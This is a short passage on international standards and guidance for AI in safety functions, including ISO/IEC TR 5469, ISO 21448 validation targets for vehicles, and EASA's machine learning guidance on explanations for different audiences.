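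International standards give more technical guidance. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses the use of AI in functions that keep equipment safe, but as a technical report it sets no binding requirements. ISO and IEC have since worked on a more detailed specification, TS 22440. For road vehicles, Burton relies on ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not capable enough. The standard requires numerical acceptance criteria and validation targets, so a truck manufacturer would need failure rates from tests as well as any explanations.

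The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine learning guidance in 2024, which separates explanations for people who operate a system from the information that developers and investigators need. EASA followed this with a formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. The guidance does not directly apply to factories, but the separation is useful there too, because a mechanic with a truck in the workshop and an engineer investigating a missed fault need different information.
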